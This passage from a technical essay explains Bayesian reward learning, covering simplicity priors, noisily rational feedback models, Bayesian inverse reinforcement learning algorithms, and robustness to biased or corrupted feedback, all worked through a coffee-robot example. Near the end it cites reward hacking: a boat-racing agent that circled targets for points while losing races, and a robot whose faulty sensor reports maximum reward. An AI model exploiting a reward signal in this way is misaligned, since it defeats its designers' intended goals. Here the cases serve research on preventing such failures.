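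Neth argues that even the convergence of forecasts fails for any version that a computer can run. The argument uses a construction by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, which starts from any computable prior over sequences of 0s and 1s and builds an infinite sequence one digit at a time. Each digit is the one that the prior gives the lower probability of coming next, or 0 if the two are equally likely. The resulting sequence is computable because the prior is, yet the prior never does better than a coin toss at predicting it and so gives it probability zero. Two computable approximations to Solomonoff's prior can give probability zero to different sequences of this kind. There is then no guarantee that shared evidence brings the two priors together, and, according to the priors themselves, there is some chance that it drives them towards total disagreement.

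Choosing a language therefore means making a judgement about people, which can be good or bad. One option is to measure a goal's simplicity by the number of words needed to state it in English, though this has its own difficulties. Davidson and colleagues built their language by reading what participants had written and adding elements for whatever kept recurring. A language built this way contains evidence about human goals before any inference begins. Their evidence came from adults inventing games in one simulated bedroom, and the language has no term for a carpet that someone wants to keep clean.

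## Modelling noisy answers and updating on them

The prior gives each reward function a starting probability, and the feedback model determines how much each answer changes it. People make mistakes, so most researchers assume that they choose better options more often than worse ones, but not always. If people never made mistakes, one answer could rule out a reward function.

### Better options more often

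The usual form of this rule is noisily rational choice, or Boltzmann rationality. If a person picks option $c$ from a set of options $C$, and $R(c)$ is the reward of that option, then

$$P(c\mid R,C)=\frac{e^{\beta R(c)}}{\sum_{c'\in C}e^{\beta R(c')}}.$$

Every option has some chance, and the chance rises exponentially with reward. With only two options, such as the routes $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$, the formula simplifies to

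$$P(\xi_1\succ\xi_2\mid R)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(R(\xi_1)-R(\xi_2))}},$$

where $\xi_1\succ\xi_2$ means that the person prefers $\xi_1$. This is the Bradley–Terry model, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Developers of language models commonly train their reward models with it.

The parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably people choose the better option. If one route is better by 1 point, a person with $\beta=0$ is guessing and picks it half the time. People pick it 73 per cent of the time at $\beta=1$, 88 per cent at $\beta=2$, and over 99 per cent at $\beta=5$. Because $\beta$ multiplies the reward, its value is meaningful only once the scale of the reward is fixed.

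*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives one argument for the exponential form. Suppose we know only that a person's choices fall short of the best reward by a certain amount on average. Of all the choice rules consistent with this, the exponential one has the highest entropy, which means it adds the fewest further assumptions. A larger average shortfall gives a smaller $\beta$. This is a reason to start from the exponential rule when little is known about someone's mistakes, but it is not evidence that people choose this way.

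### What the person chose from

The formula needs a set of options, and for most kinds of feedback nobody writes that set down. Jeon and colleagues propose a recipe. The designer first works out what the person could have done instead, and then maps each of those options to robot behaviour, because the reward function scores only behaviour. They call this mapping the grounding function, $\psi$. If it maps each option to a single route, then

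$$P(c\mid R,C)=\frac{e^{\beta R(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c'\in C}e^{\beta R(\psi(c'))}}.$$

| Feedback | What the person chose from | Behaviour that each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two routes on show | The route itself |
| Demonstration | Every route the person could have taken | The route itself |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given the robot's arm | The robot's route, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
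| Switching off | Switching off or doing nothing | The route so far and then standing still, or the whole planned route |

The set of options determines what the feedback can reveal. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to reach a goal near a rug. Comparing two routes that both reach the goal gives evidence only about the rug. So does a correction, because every corrected route still ends at the goal. A demonstration gives evidence about both, since the person could have gone somewhere else.

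The recipe also covers evidence left unintentionally. If a carpet on the shortest path is still pristine, the people who live there have probably been walking around it. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies the recipe to six kinds of feedback, including descriptions, in which a person assigns a reward to states and actions with certain features.

Jeon and colleagues warn that the set of options a person chose from is easy to get wrong when it is left unstated. Suppose a chair blocked the way around the carpet during a demonstration, so the person had to walk across the carpet. A robot that assumes the person could have gone around will count the crossing as evidence that the carpet does not matter.

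### Three answers about coffee

We return to the coffee robot, with $\beta=2$ and a prior that assigns two bits of complexity to each feature a reward function uses. The laptop-only and carpet-only rewards each get a weight of $1/4$, and "both" gets $1/16$. Dividing by the total gives prior probabilities of 0.44, 0.44 and 0.11. The person then answers three questions.

| After this answer | Laptop-only | Carpet-only | Both |
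|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| Prefers the route avoiding both hazards to the one crossing both | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Prefers the carpet route to the laptop route | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Prefers the laptop route to the carpet route | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

For the first answer, the better route scores 1 point higher under the laptop-only and carpet-only rewards and 2 points higher under "both". The Bradley–Terry formula gives the answer probabilities of 0.88, 0.88 and 0.98. Multiplying these by the weights gives 0.220, 0.220 and 0.061, and dividing each by their total, 0.502, gives the second row. The answer barely changes the weights because it was likely under all three reward functions.

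The second answer has a probability of 0.88 under the laptop-only reward, 0.12 under the carpet-only reward and 0.50 under "both", which assigns equal reward to the two routes. The laptop-only reward is then much more probable than the others.

The third answer contradicts the second, so at least one looks like a mistake. The laptop-only and carpet-only rewards each predicted one of the two answers well and the other badly, so they are equally probable again. The probability of the "both" reward doubles, because we would expect someone who minds both hazards equally to waver between these routes.

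The simplicity prior assigns equal probability to the laptop-only and carpet-only rewards because they are equally simple. Only an answer that is more likely under one reward than the other can break the tie, and an opposite answer restores it.

A demonstration would have provided more information than the first comparison did. Suppose the person can choose among all four kinds of route and walks the one that avoids both hazards. Someone who minds only the laptop would have crossed the carpet about half the time, so the demonstration has a probability of only 0.44 under the laptop-only reward. It has the same probability under the carpet-only reward, and 0.78 under "both". Three such demonstrations make "both" the most probable reward function, at 0.41, despite its lower prior probability. It would take 13 comparisons like the first one for "both" to overtake the other two.

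Jeon and colleagues let a simulated robot choose the type of feedback it expected to learn most from. Demonstrations were best while the robot knew little, and comparisons were best later for fine-tuning.

### Guessing how reliable people are

The calculation took $\beta=2$ as known, but in practice someone has to choose $\beta$. Setting it too high is dangerous because one mistaken answer can then produce near certainty in the wrong reward function. A single answer to the question about the carpet and laptop routes multiplies the odds between the laptop-only and carpet-only rewards by $e^{\beta}$, which is 7.4 at $\beta=2$ and 148 at $\beta=5$.

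As $\beta$ grows without limit, each answer becomes a strict constraint that rules out any reward function ranking the chosen option below another. The second coffee answer then eliminates the carpet-only reward, and the third eliminates the laptop-only reward. Only the "both" reward is left, even if the person minds only the laptop and made one mistake.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that, in simulations and a user study, overestimating people's reliability made the inferred rewards much worse. Fitting $\beta$ to data for each type of feedback worked better than using a default value, even when people made systematic errors that the model does not describe. The paper also reports that when people act very suboptimally, comparisons become more informative than demonstrations, even if $\beta$ is the same for both.

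Using a single $\beta$ per feedback type treats every answer of that type as equally reliable. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying $\beta$ with the context of each comparison, so that answers which probably reflect a bias count for less.

### If human values are complex

A common objection to simplicity priors is that human values are not simple. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, divides this idea into three claims. The first is that human values contain many independent facts that no simple rule generates. The second is that attempts to reduce them to one elegant principle, such as pleasure, fail. The third is that values are fragile, so a definition that is 95 per cent complete may secure none of the value. Arbital's example is a definition of a life well lived that omits only the requirement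 that a conscious observer experience it.

A simplicity prior is compatible with all three claims, because evidence can outweigh the prior's penalty on complex reward functions. Arbital's thesis is about goals that programmers write down without further data from people, and it explicitly exempts systems that learn values by observing or asking.

How much evidence this takes can be worked out. Suppose the true reward function is 100 bits longer than a rival, so it starts $2^{100}$ times less probable. Suppose also that each question offers two options that differ by 1 point under the true function, that $\beta=2$, and that the rival predicts every answer at chance. An answer that agrees with the true function has a probability of 0.88 under it and 0.5 under the rival, which is worth $\log_2(0.88/0.5)=0.82$ bits in its favour. A mistaken answer costs it 2.07 bits. The average gain per answer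 is

$$0.88\log_2\frac{0.88}{0.5}+0.12\log_2\frac{0.12}{0.5}\approx 0.47\ \text{bits},$$

so overcoming the handicap takes about 210 answers. A definition 1,000 bytes longer than its rival, or 8,000 bits, would need about 17,000.

These numbers are encouraging, but they assume that the rival reward function predicts no better than chance. Even a crude reward function usually predicts most answers correctly. If it differs from the true one on only one question in twenty, and predicts at chance there, overcoming the 100-bit handicap takes about 4,200 answers. If the two functions predict the same answers to every question asked, collecting more answers won't overcome the handicap.

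According to Arbital, the data may lack the distinctions needed to test each of the 1,000 bytes, and leaving 50 of them ambiguous could be very bad. About 850 well-aimed answers could supply those 50 bytes, or 400 bits, but a million answers about other matters would supply none of them. Where the answers leave a gap, a simplicity prior will fill it with whatever is shortest, as it did for the robot that never saw a carpet. Finding questions that test each bit of human values is therefore a bigger obstacle than the number of bits.

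### PolicyWalk

When there are too many reward functions to list in a table, Ramachandran and Amir sample from the posterior with PolicyWalk, an algorithm that moves from one reward function to another and spends more time at the more probable ones.

Its feedback model covers single actions. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the discounted reward that a person can expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. In its usual form, the model is

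$$P(a\mid s,R)=\frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}}.$$

PolicyWalk then proceeds as follows.

1. Choose a random reward for every state, from a grid of evenly spaced values, and compute the best policy for those rewards.
2. Pick a neighbouring point on the grid at random as a proposal.
3. Work out what each action would be worth under the proposed rewards if the current policy stayed in place. If some action now beats the one in the policy, update the policy. This is usually quick, because the new best policy tends to be close to the old one.
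4. Divide the posterior probability of the proposed rewards by that of the current ones. If the ratio is 1 or more, move to the proposal. Otherwise, move with a probability equal to the ratio.
5. Return to step 2, keeping a record of every reward function visited.

Step 4 keeps the walk from getting stuck at the nearest peak. After the second coffee answer, for example, a walk at the laptop-only reward would accept a proposed move to the carpet-only reward 14 per cent of the time. In the long run, the walk visits each reward function in proportion to its posterior probability, so the average of the record approaches the posterior mean.

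Ramachandran and Amir tested PolicyWalk with a uniform prior on random problems of 10 to 1,000 states. The demonstrators were simulated agents that fell slightly short of optimal, either because they had not finished learning or because they planned only a limited number of steps ahead. PolicyWalk recovered the rewards substantially better than Ng and Russell's algorithm, and the resulting policies lost less reward.

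The feedback model in the original version wrongly treats the denominator of the formula as a constant, although its value depends on the reward function. Without the denominator, adding the same amount to every reward makes any behaviour look more probable. Later methods keep the denominator.

Ramachandran and Amir also prove that the walk converges quickly, in a number of steps that grows roughly with the square of the number of states. The proof requires a uniform prior and very small rewards, at most about $1/N$ for $N$ states. They consider the limit on rewards harmless, since scaling the rewards up afterwards leaves the best policy unchanged. But with rewards this small and $\beta$ fixed, even the whole record of behaviour can shift the odds between two reward functions only by a limited factor, which is why the proof works. Raising $\beta$ to compensate makes the guaranteed number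 of steps grow exponentially.

### The most probable reward function

An approach that needs less computation is to find only the peak of the posterior, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. Choi and Kim argue in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this is also safer than averaging, because the average includes many reward functions that conflict with the demonstrations.

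Their example has five states in a row. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other jumps back to the first state. The true rewards are 0.1 at the first state, 1 at the last and 0 in between, so the best policy is to try to move right in every state. The learner sees the optimal action in every state and has to infer the two end rewards, which lie between 0 and 1. The most probable reward function gives the correct policy, but the posterior mean makes jumping back the best action in the first state, which contradicts the demonstration.

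Choi and Kim point out that this happens even though they centred the priors on the true rewards. But those priors are so wide that cutting them off at 0 and 1 leaves them nearly flat, with averages of about 0.47 and 0.54. The two ends therefore start out almost equally good on average. A narrower prior would have reduced the problem.

Choi and Kim search for the peak with gradient ascent, which repeatedly changes the rewards in the direction that raises the posterior fastest. Computing the best policy for each new set of rewards is the slow step, so the algorithm stores each policy with the range of rewards over which it remains optimal, and reuses the policy within that range. The search may end at a local peak instead of the highest one.

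The tests used grids of 24 by 24 and 32 by 32 positions, divided into regions with one reward weight each, and 10 demonstrations of 50 steps. With a Gaussian prior, the peak gave better policies than the average in all four settings where both produced results, and with a uniform prior it did so in three of the four.

In the same experiment, the prior had a large effect on the accuracy of the inferred reward weights but little effect on how well the policies performed on the grid where the demonstrations took place. On the smaller grid with 36 regions, replacing the uniform prior with the Gaussian one from which the true weights were drawn cut the error in the inferred weights from 4.45 to 0.83. The policies performed about equally well, losing 0.13 under the uniform prior and 0.16 under the Gaussian.

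### From values back to rewards

PolicyWalk is slow mainly because finding $Q^*$ from a reward function means solving a planning problem. Going the other way is easy. Given the values of all the actions, the reward for each one is

$$R(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a').$$

The immediate reward is the action's total value minus the discounted value of what follows. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, uses this relation in an algorithm called ValueWalk. The algorithm proposes values, derives the rewards from them, applies the prior to the rewards and the feedback model to the values, and then accepts or rejects the proposal. Because each step is a simple formula, ValueWalk can use the slope of the posterior to make long moves to other probable reward functions.

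The table shows the seconds of computing needed to get the equivalent of one independent sample on grids of three sizes. Its middle row is for a version of PolicyWalk that also uses the gradient.

| Algorithm | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.9 | 9 | 246 |
| PolicyWalk with slopes | 0.8 | 4 | 18 |
| ValueWalk | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The smallest grid also shows why a full posterior is useful. The demonstrator always headed for a corner where the task ended and the true reward was 10. The posterior also included mildly negative rewards for that corner, because the demonstrator might have gone there to escape worse rewards elsewhere. A single reward estimate would not show this possibility.

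ValueWalk is still slow on larger problems. On three simulated control tasks, including landing a spacecraft, it took between 2 and 19 hours on one graphics processor. An older approximate method called AVRIL took 1 to 5 minutes, but needed more demonstrations to match the demonstrator's performance.

### Approximating the posterior

Variational inference is faster than sampling because it assumes the posterior has a convenient shape, such as a bell curve, and only has to adjust that shape to fit as well as possible. AVRIL works this way, but it keeps only a single estimate of the action values, so it understates the uncertainty about the rewards. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) presents QVIRL, which keeps a full distribution over the action values instead.

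A neural network gives each action's value a mean and a standard deviation, and also determines how strongly the values of different actions are correlated. The formula for deriving rewards from values then yields a distribution over rewards. Training minimises

$$-\sum_{(s,a)}\log P(a\mid s)\;+\;\mathrm{KL}\big(q(R)\,\|\,P(R)\big).$$

The first term is small when the model predicts the demonstrated actions well. The second measures how far the inferred distribution over rewards, $q(R)$, has moved from the prior, so a prior that favours simple rewards affects the objective through this term.

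Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues first tested the methods on 100 random grids of 64 states, with five demonstrations of five steps each and ValueWalk's samples as the reference. A well-calibrated 90 per cent interval should contain the true reward in 90 per cent of cases. QVIRL's intervals did so in 90 per cent, ValueWalk's in 89 per cent and AVRIL's in 52 per cent. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best policy 100, policies based on the average inferred reward scored 71 for QVIRL, 75 for ValueWalk and −22 for AVRIL.

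QVIRL also works on problems far too large for ValueWalk. It learned two Atari games from raw screen images, which no earlier Bayesian method had done. With 20 demonstrations, it scored 19.7 at Pong and 701 at Space Invaders. IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that does not estimate uncertainty, scored 20.0 and 740.

The prior needs more manual design at this scale. The researchers built the Atari prior from several measures of image similarity, including patches of the screen and movement between frames, and weighted them separately for each game. On large problems they can also compare the inferred rewards with the prior only at sampled states, so they multiply the second term by a coefficient that needs tuning. The strength of the preference for simple rewards therefore no longer follows from Bayes' rule alone.

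All these tests used simulated demonstrators and gave QVIRL the correct $\beta$. A separate test on grids also used wrong values. With few demonstrations, QVIRL did best when it underestimated the demonstrator's reliability. Overall, a slight underestimate of $\beta$ did less harm than an overestimate, in line with the 2022 study.

### Combining different kinds of feedback

Each kind of feedback has its own feedback model, but they can all refer to the same reward function. If the pieces of feedback are independent once the reward function is known, their probabilities multiply:

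$$P(R\mid D)\;\propto\;P(R)\prod_m P(D_m\mid R),$$

where $D_m$ is all the feedback of type $m$. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, do this for comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and emergency stops. Comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model, and demonstrations follow the same action model as in PolicyWalk.

For ratings, they assume that a person judges a route's total reward with some random error and reports which of several bands it falls into. The bands can differ in width, since moving from 4 to 5 stars may take a larger increase in reward than moving from 2 to 3. For stops, they add up how much reward each action has lost compared with the best available one, counting recent losses more heavily. The larger this total, the more likely the person is to intervene at the next moment. A late stop is therefore evidence that the earlier actions were tolerable.

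MAVRL was tested in three grid worlds and three control tasks, with results averaged over 10 runs. Each grid world had 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 256 stops and one demonstration. The scores below use the same kind of scale as before, except that 100 is the score of a policy trained on the true reward, so another policy can score above 100 by chance.

| Task | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | All four |
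|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59.2 | 80.4 | 41.1 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 80.0 | 95.0 | 58.8 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| Grid with a trap | 78.3 | 46.5 | 60.4 | 46.1 | 95.3 |
| Acrobot | 74.4 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 97.9 |
| CartPole | 92.2 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 100.0 |
| Lunar Lander | 47.5 | 115.7 | 56.6 | 69.3 | 93.5 |

The combination did best on all three grids, tied for best on CartPole, and did worse than demonstrations alone on Lunar Lander. Part of its advantage comes from having more feedback. When Baur and colleagues held the total amount of feedback constant, combinations still matched or beat the best single type on the control tasks, but on the grids a single informative type often beat a combination.

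Mixing feedback types also protected against some kinds of bad feedback. The researchers made one type differ from what its model assumed, for example by making it noisier. On the cliff and sparse-reward grids, MAVRL kept at least 90 per cent of its score when the faulty type was comparisons, ratings or stops, but only 38 to 50 per cent when it was demonstrations, even though it had only one demonstration.

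MAVRL took under 5 seconds on a grid where sampling took about 155 seconds. But like AVRIL, which it builds on, it keeps only a single estimate of the action values, so its uncertainty estimates may be too small. The tests mainly measured the quality of its policies and rewards rather than its uncertainty estimates. All the feedback was simulated. Real people may bring the same misunderstanding to both their ratings and their comparisons, and multiplying the probabilities would then count one mistake twice.

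### Several imperfect demonstrators

Feedback often comes from more than one person. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) warns that if those people want different things, fitting one reward function to all of them gives an average that represents none of them. Its method sorts demonstrations into groups with the Chinese restaurant process and infers a reward function for each group.

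Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, consider people who want the same thing but are good at different parts of the task. They do without a noise model. For each demonstrator $k$, someone declares a limit $\epsilon_k$ on how far that person's behaviour falls short of the best possible. The method then keeps every reward function that satisfies

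$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi)-J_R(\pi_k)\le\epsilon_k\quad\text{for every }k,$$

where $J_R(\pi)$ is the average discounted reward of a policy $\pi$ under $R$, and $\pi_k$ is the demonstrator's policy. Each new demonstrator can only shrink this set. Kim and colleagues prove that, with enough variety among the demonstrators, the set can narrow to reward functions under which the truly best policy is optimal, even if nobody demonstrated that policy.

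The set still contains useless reward functions, such as one that is the same everywhere. Kim and colleagues choose the reward function in the set that puts the demonstrators furthest ahead of a policy known to be poor. This rule selects among the candidates, as a simplicity prior does in Bayesian methods, but it favours a large performance gap instead of a short description.

They tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that serve as shortcuts. In the harder version, each demonstrator knew about only one portal and took the long way around the others. They measured how far the truly best policy fell short of optimal under the inferred reward, averaged over 20 random maps. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. For maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method based on noisily rational choice, it barely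 changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. That method treats frequent behaviour as good behaviour, and 19 of the 20 demonstrators walked past any given portal.

A second test used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on arithmetic problems that require calls to five tools. Each of five simulated demonstrators could use only one tool and made dummy calls for the rest. The inferred reward ranked the ideal answer above a nearly correct one 64 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75 per cent with all five. The maximum entropy method averaged 32 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected by chance.

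Both tests suit the new method, because the demonstrators' errors came from ignorance rather than the random slips that noisily rational choice describes. The method also needs the limits $\epsilon_k$, which are often unknown in practice. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them while checking the results on held-out data. A limit that is too low permanently removes the true reward function from the set, whereas a $\beta$ that is too high can make it improbable, but later answers can still restore it.

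## Feedback that is wrong in a consistent direction

Later answers can correct the errors caused by a $\beta$ that is too high, but they can't correct a systematic error in the feedback. Suppose the person teaching the coffee robot cares about both the laptop and the carpet, but a chair blocks their view of the laptop. They answer honestly and carefully but are wrong about the laptop every time.

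This example continues the earlier one from its first answer, with $\beta=2$ and prior weights of $1/4$ for laptop-only, $1/4$ for carpet-only and $1/16$ for "both". From then on, the person keeps preferring the laptop route to the carpet route.

| Answers preferring the laptop route | Laptop-only | Carpet-only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.12 |
| 5 | under 0.001 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
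| 10 | under 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

Each of these answers has a probability of 0.88 under the carpet-only reward and 0.50 under "both", so each one makes "both", the true reward function, less probable relative to the carpet-only reward.

More answers will not correct the error even if we add the missing hypothesis, that the person cares about both hazards but cannot see the laptop. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the person cannot see the laptop, this hypothesis starts with a weight of $1/16\times 1/10=1/160$, against $1/4$ for carpet-only, so the odds are 40 to 1 against it. Someone who cannot see the laptop thinks the laptop route loses no points and the carpet route loses 1. The new hypothesis therefore gives every answer the same probability as carpet-only does, and the odds stay at 40 to 1 however many answers the person gives.

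The repair's one benefit is that the probability of carpet-only levels off at $40/41$, or about 98 per cent, instead of climbing towards 1. The robot therefore stays slightly unsure about the laptop, but a doubt of 2 per cent won't stop it from flying over the laptop to save half a point of effort.

Even a perfect feedback model would not be enough to identify the reward function. If the robot knew for certain that the person could not see the laptop, the odds of carpet-only against "both" would stay at the prior's 4 to 1. Modelling the error correctly only replaces it with ambiguity, like that of the demonstrations in rooms without a carpet.

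### Modelling a named bias

A bias is easier to correct when it affects some choices more than others. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) presents a feedback model that allows for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. Hyperbolic discounting multiplies the value of a reward $d$ steps away by $1/(1+kd)$. With $k=1$ and $d$ in days, a person chooses \$100 today over \$110 tomorrow, but prefers \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30. On day 30, the same person switches and takes the \$100.

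Some people foresee such reversals and others do not. In one of the paper's examples, Alice sets out for a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut shop and gives in. Beth has similar tastes but takes a longer route that avoids the shop. A model that allows only for random noise has to treat both walks as mistakes. Evans and colleagues instead use Bayes' rule to jointly infer the person's utilities, beliefs, discount rate, noise level and degree of foresight from the same walks.

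Given three walks by one person, two ending at the donut shop and one at the cafe, the model assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the cafe. A model that leaves out time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts. Of 50 people who saw the same walks, 54 per cent also judged that the person preferred the cafe. Both figures are close to a half, and the model's agreement with human judges does not show that either is right. But the example shows how a person can prefer the option they choose less often.

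Allowing for more biases also allows more explanations of the same behavior. If a noodle shop further along is closed, Beth may have taken her detour because she wanted noodles and did not know the shop was closed. Both the model and a group of 40 people rated explanations based on this kind of ignorance above self-control when they had no information about what the walker knew.

The method requires the designer to name the bias and describe how it works. It also requires the person to make some choices that they would make differently if they had the preference but not the bias. Beth's detour is such a choice, but the person behind the chair never makes one. A more ambitious approach infers the whole planner along with the reward function, which requires further assumptions.

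### Estimating how reliable each action is

An algorithm can also look for bad feedback without knowing what caused it. *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise*, by Zheng, Liu and Ni, replaces the single $\beta$ in PolicyWalk's feedback model with a separate reliability $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, for each demonstrated action. The paper sets $\alpha=e^{-\gamma^2}$, where $\gamma$ is a hidden variable and not the discount factor, and gives $\gamma$ a Laplacian prior. Under this prior, most actions are likely to be fully reliable and a few almost worthless. The algorithm alternates between estimating each action's reliability under the current reward function and re-estimating the reward function with less weight on unreliable actions.

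In grid worlds where 10 per cent of the simulated paths were nearly random, Zheng and colleagues' method recovered the rewards better than Ramachandran and Amir's method or a version with a Gaussian prior, which did not discount bad paths enough. Zheng and colleagues then used over 3,000 taxi trips on about 500 road segments in Shenzhen to learn how drivers choose efficient routes with a passenger aboard. They let about 10 per cent of the training trips have no passenger or an obvious detour. Their method predicted held-out passenger trips better than either alternative.

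The method relies on most of the feedback being good. If the person behind the chair glimpses the laptop once in twenty answers, the algorithm will tend to discard the one correct answer because it disagrees with the rest. A low $\alpha$ only makes an action uninformative, so it cannot turn a consistently wrong answer into evidence for the right one.

### People who are still learning

Someone new to a film service may try many genres before discovering that they like thrillers. A model that assumes the early choices reflect settled preferences will infer that the person likes genres they were only trying out. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) works out what an observer can infer from such a person's choices under two different assumptions.

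The weaker assumption is that the person's average regret per choice shrinks to zero. An observer can then learn which action is best by assuming it is whatever the person did last. With rewards between 0 and 1, the total loss from following this rule is at most 1 more than the upper bound on the person's own regret. But the observer cannot in general learn the rest of the reward function. Someone who watches only thrillers has no regret whether thrillers are the best genre or all genres are equally good.

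The stronger assumption is that the person makes noisily rational choices based on an estimate of the rewards, and that this estimate converges to the truth. The observer can then count how often the person takes each action. If $p(a)$ is the share of choices that go to action $a$, the difference between two rewards is approximately

$$R(a)-R(b)\approx\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p(a)}{p(b)}.$$

With $\beta=2$, a split of 88 to 12 means a difference of 1 point. Early choices distort the shares, but they make up less of the record as it grows. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a bound on the total error. Under this bound, the average error shrinks to zero if the person learns fast enough and keeps taking every action often enough.

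These theorems concern idealised learners, and it is a lot to expect people to converge perfectly. The person behind the chair doesn't get closer to the truth with practice, because nothing in the task reveals the laptop.

### Corrupted rewards and independent observations

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) consider what happens when the designer assumes nothing about the errors. The agent they study observes a reward in each state that may differ from the true reward. They cite an agent trained on a boat racing game that circled through the same targets, scoring highly but losing every race. They also imagine a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward.

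If any corruption is possible, no agent can guarantee a regret below half that of the worst possible policy. The proof is short. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $G$ be the true reward an agent collects over $t$ steps. Let $M$ and $m$ be the most and the least that any policy could collect. Now imagine a mirror world where every true reward $r$ becomes $1-r$ and the corruption changes to match, so that the agent observes exactly the same rewards. It therefore behaves the same way and collects $t-G$, while the best policy there collects $t-m$. The regrets in the two worlds add up to

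$$(M-G)+\big((t-m)-(t-G)\big)=M-m.$$

Therefore, at least one of them is $(M-m)/2$ or more, where $M-m$ is the regret of the worst policy. In the house robot's mirror world, the shower really is wonderful and baking cakes is bad.

Limiting the corruption does not necessarily help. Everitt and colleagues construct cases in which at most two states are corrupt, the agent can go anywhere, and good states are plentiful. A Bayesian agent that tries to maximise the true reward can still have an average regret of $1-1/n$ per step, where $n$ is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 100 such states, that is 0.99 out of a possible 1. This happens because the agent can observe a state's reward only from that state, so it has no other observation that could show the reward is exaggerated.

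The agent can avoid this problem if it can learn about a state's reward from other states, for example by watching a supervisor, reading stories about what people value, or receiving an occasional careful evaluation. Suppose at most $q$ states give corrupt observations. If the agent can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ different states, it can recover the true reward function in finite expected time. In the second case, a majority vote is enough because at most $q$ of the observations can be wrong. The Bayesian agent's average regret then falls to zero.

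For the coffee robot, the second source could be a colleague in the doorway who has the same preferences and can see the laptop. Suppose the colleague prefers a route that avoids both hazards to one that goes over the laptop. This answer has a probability of 0.88 under "both" and 0.50 under carpet-only, so it multiplies the odds in favour of "both" by 1.76. Seven such answers are enough to overturn the 40 to 1 odds against "both", which millions of answers from behind the chair could not change.

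The second source of feedback has to make different errors from the first. Three people sitting behind the same chair will make the same error, so a vote among them won't correct it. Everitt and colleagues make their assumption for faulty sensors, whose errors depend on the agent's location and not on what it is observing. They say that systematic human irrationality probably calls for different assumptions.

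### Which wrong feedback models do little harm

Every feedback model is somewhat wrong, so it matters which errors still allow an adequate reward function to be inferred. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answer this for an observer with unlimited data on one person's policy. Their weaker standard requires the inferred reward function to have the same best policies as the true one, and their stronger standard also requires it to rank all other policies in the same order.

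| What the model assumes | How the person differs | Same best policies? | Same ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisily rational choice | A different $\beta$ | Yes | Yes |
| Noisily rational choice | Another rule that still favours the best actions in every state | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| Noisily rational choice | Takes a worse action most often in some state | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Perfectly optimal choice | Any difference | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
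| Any of the standard models | A different discount factor, or different odds for what each action leads to | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

The second row is reassuring because the exponential formula is only a guess about how people act. If someone takes every action at least occasionally and the best ones most often, the inferred best policy can still be correct even if the formula is wrong. The person behind the chair belongs in the third row because, in rooms with a laptop, they take another route more often than the best one.

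The first row is for unlimited data on a single policy, where a wrong $\beta$ only changes the scale of the inferred rewards. A wrong $\beta$ still distorts the posterior when there are few answers or a fixed list of candidates, like the coffee robot's three, so the row is consistent with the earlier finding that overestimating $\beta$ does serious harm.

In a follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study how large the resulting errors can be. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies identically, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. They prove that any error in the discount factor or in the probabilities of each action's results, however small, can put the inferred reward function at a distance of 0.5 or more from the true one.

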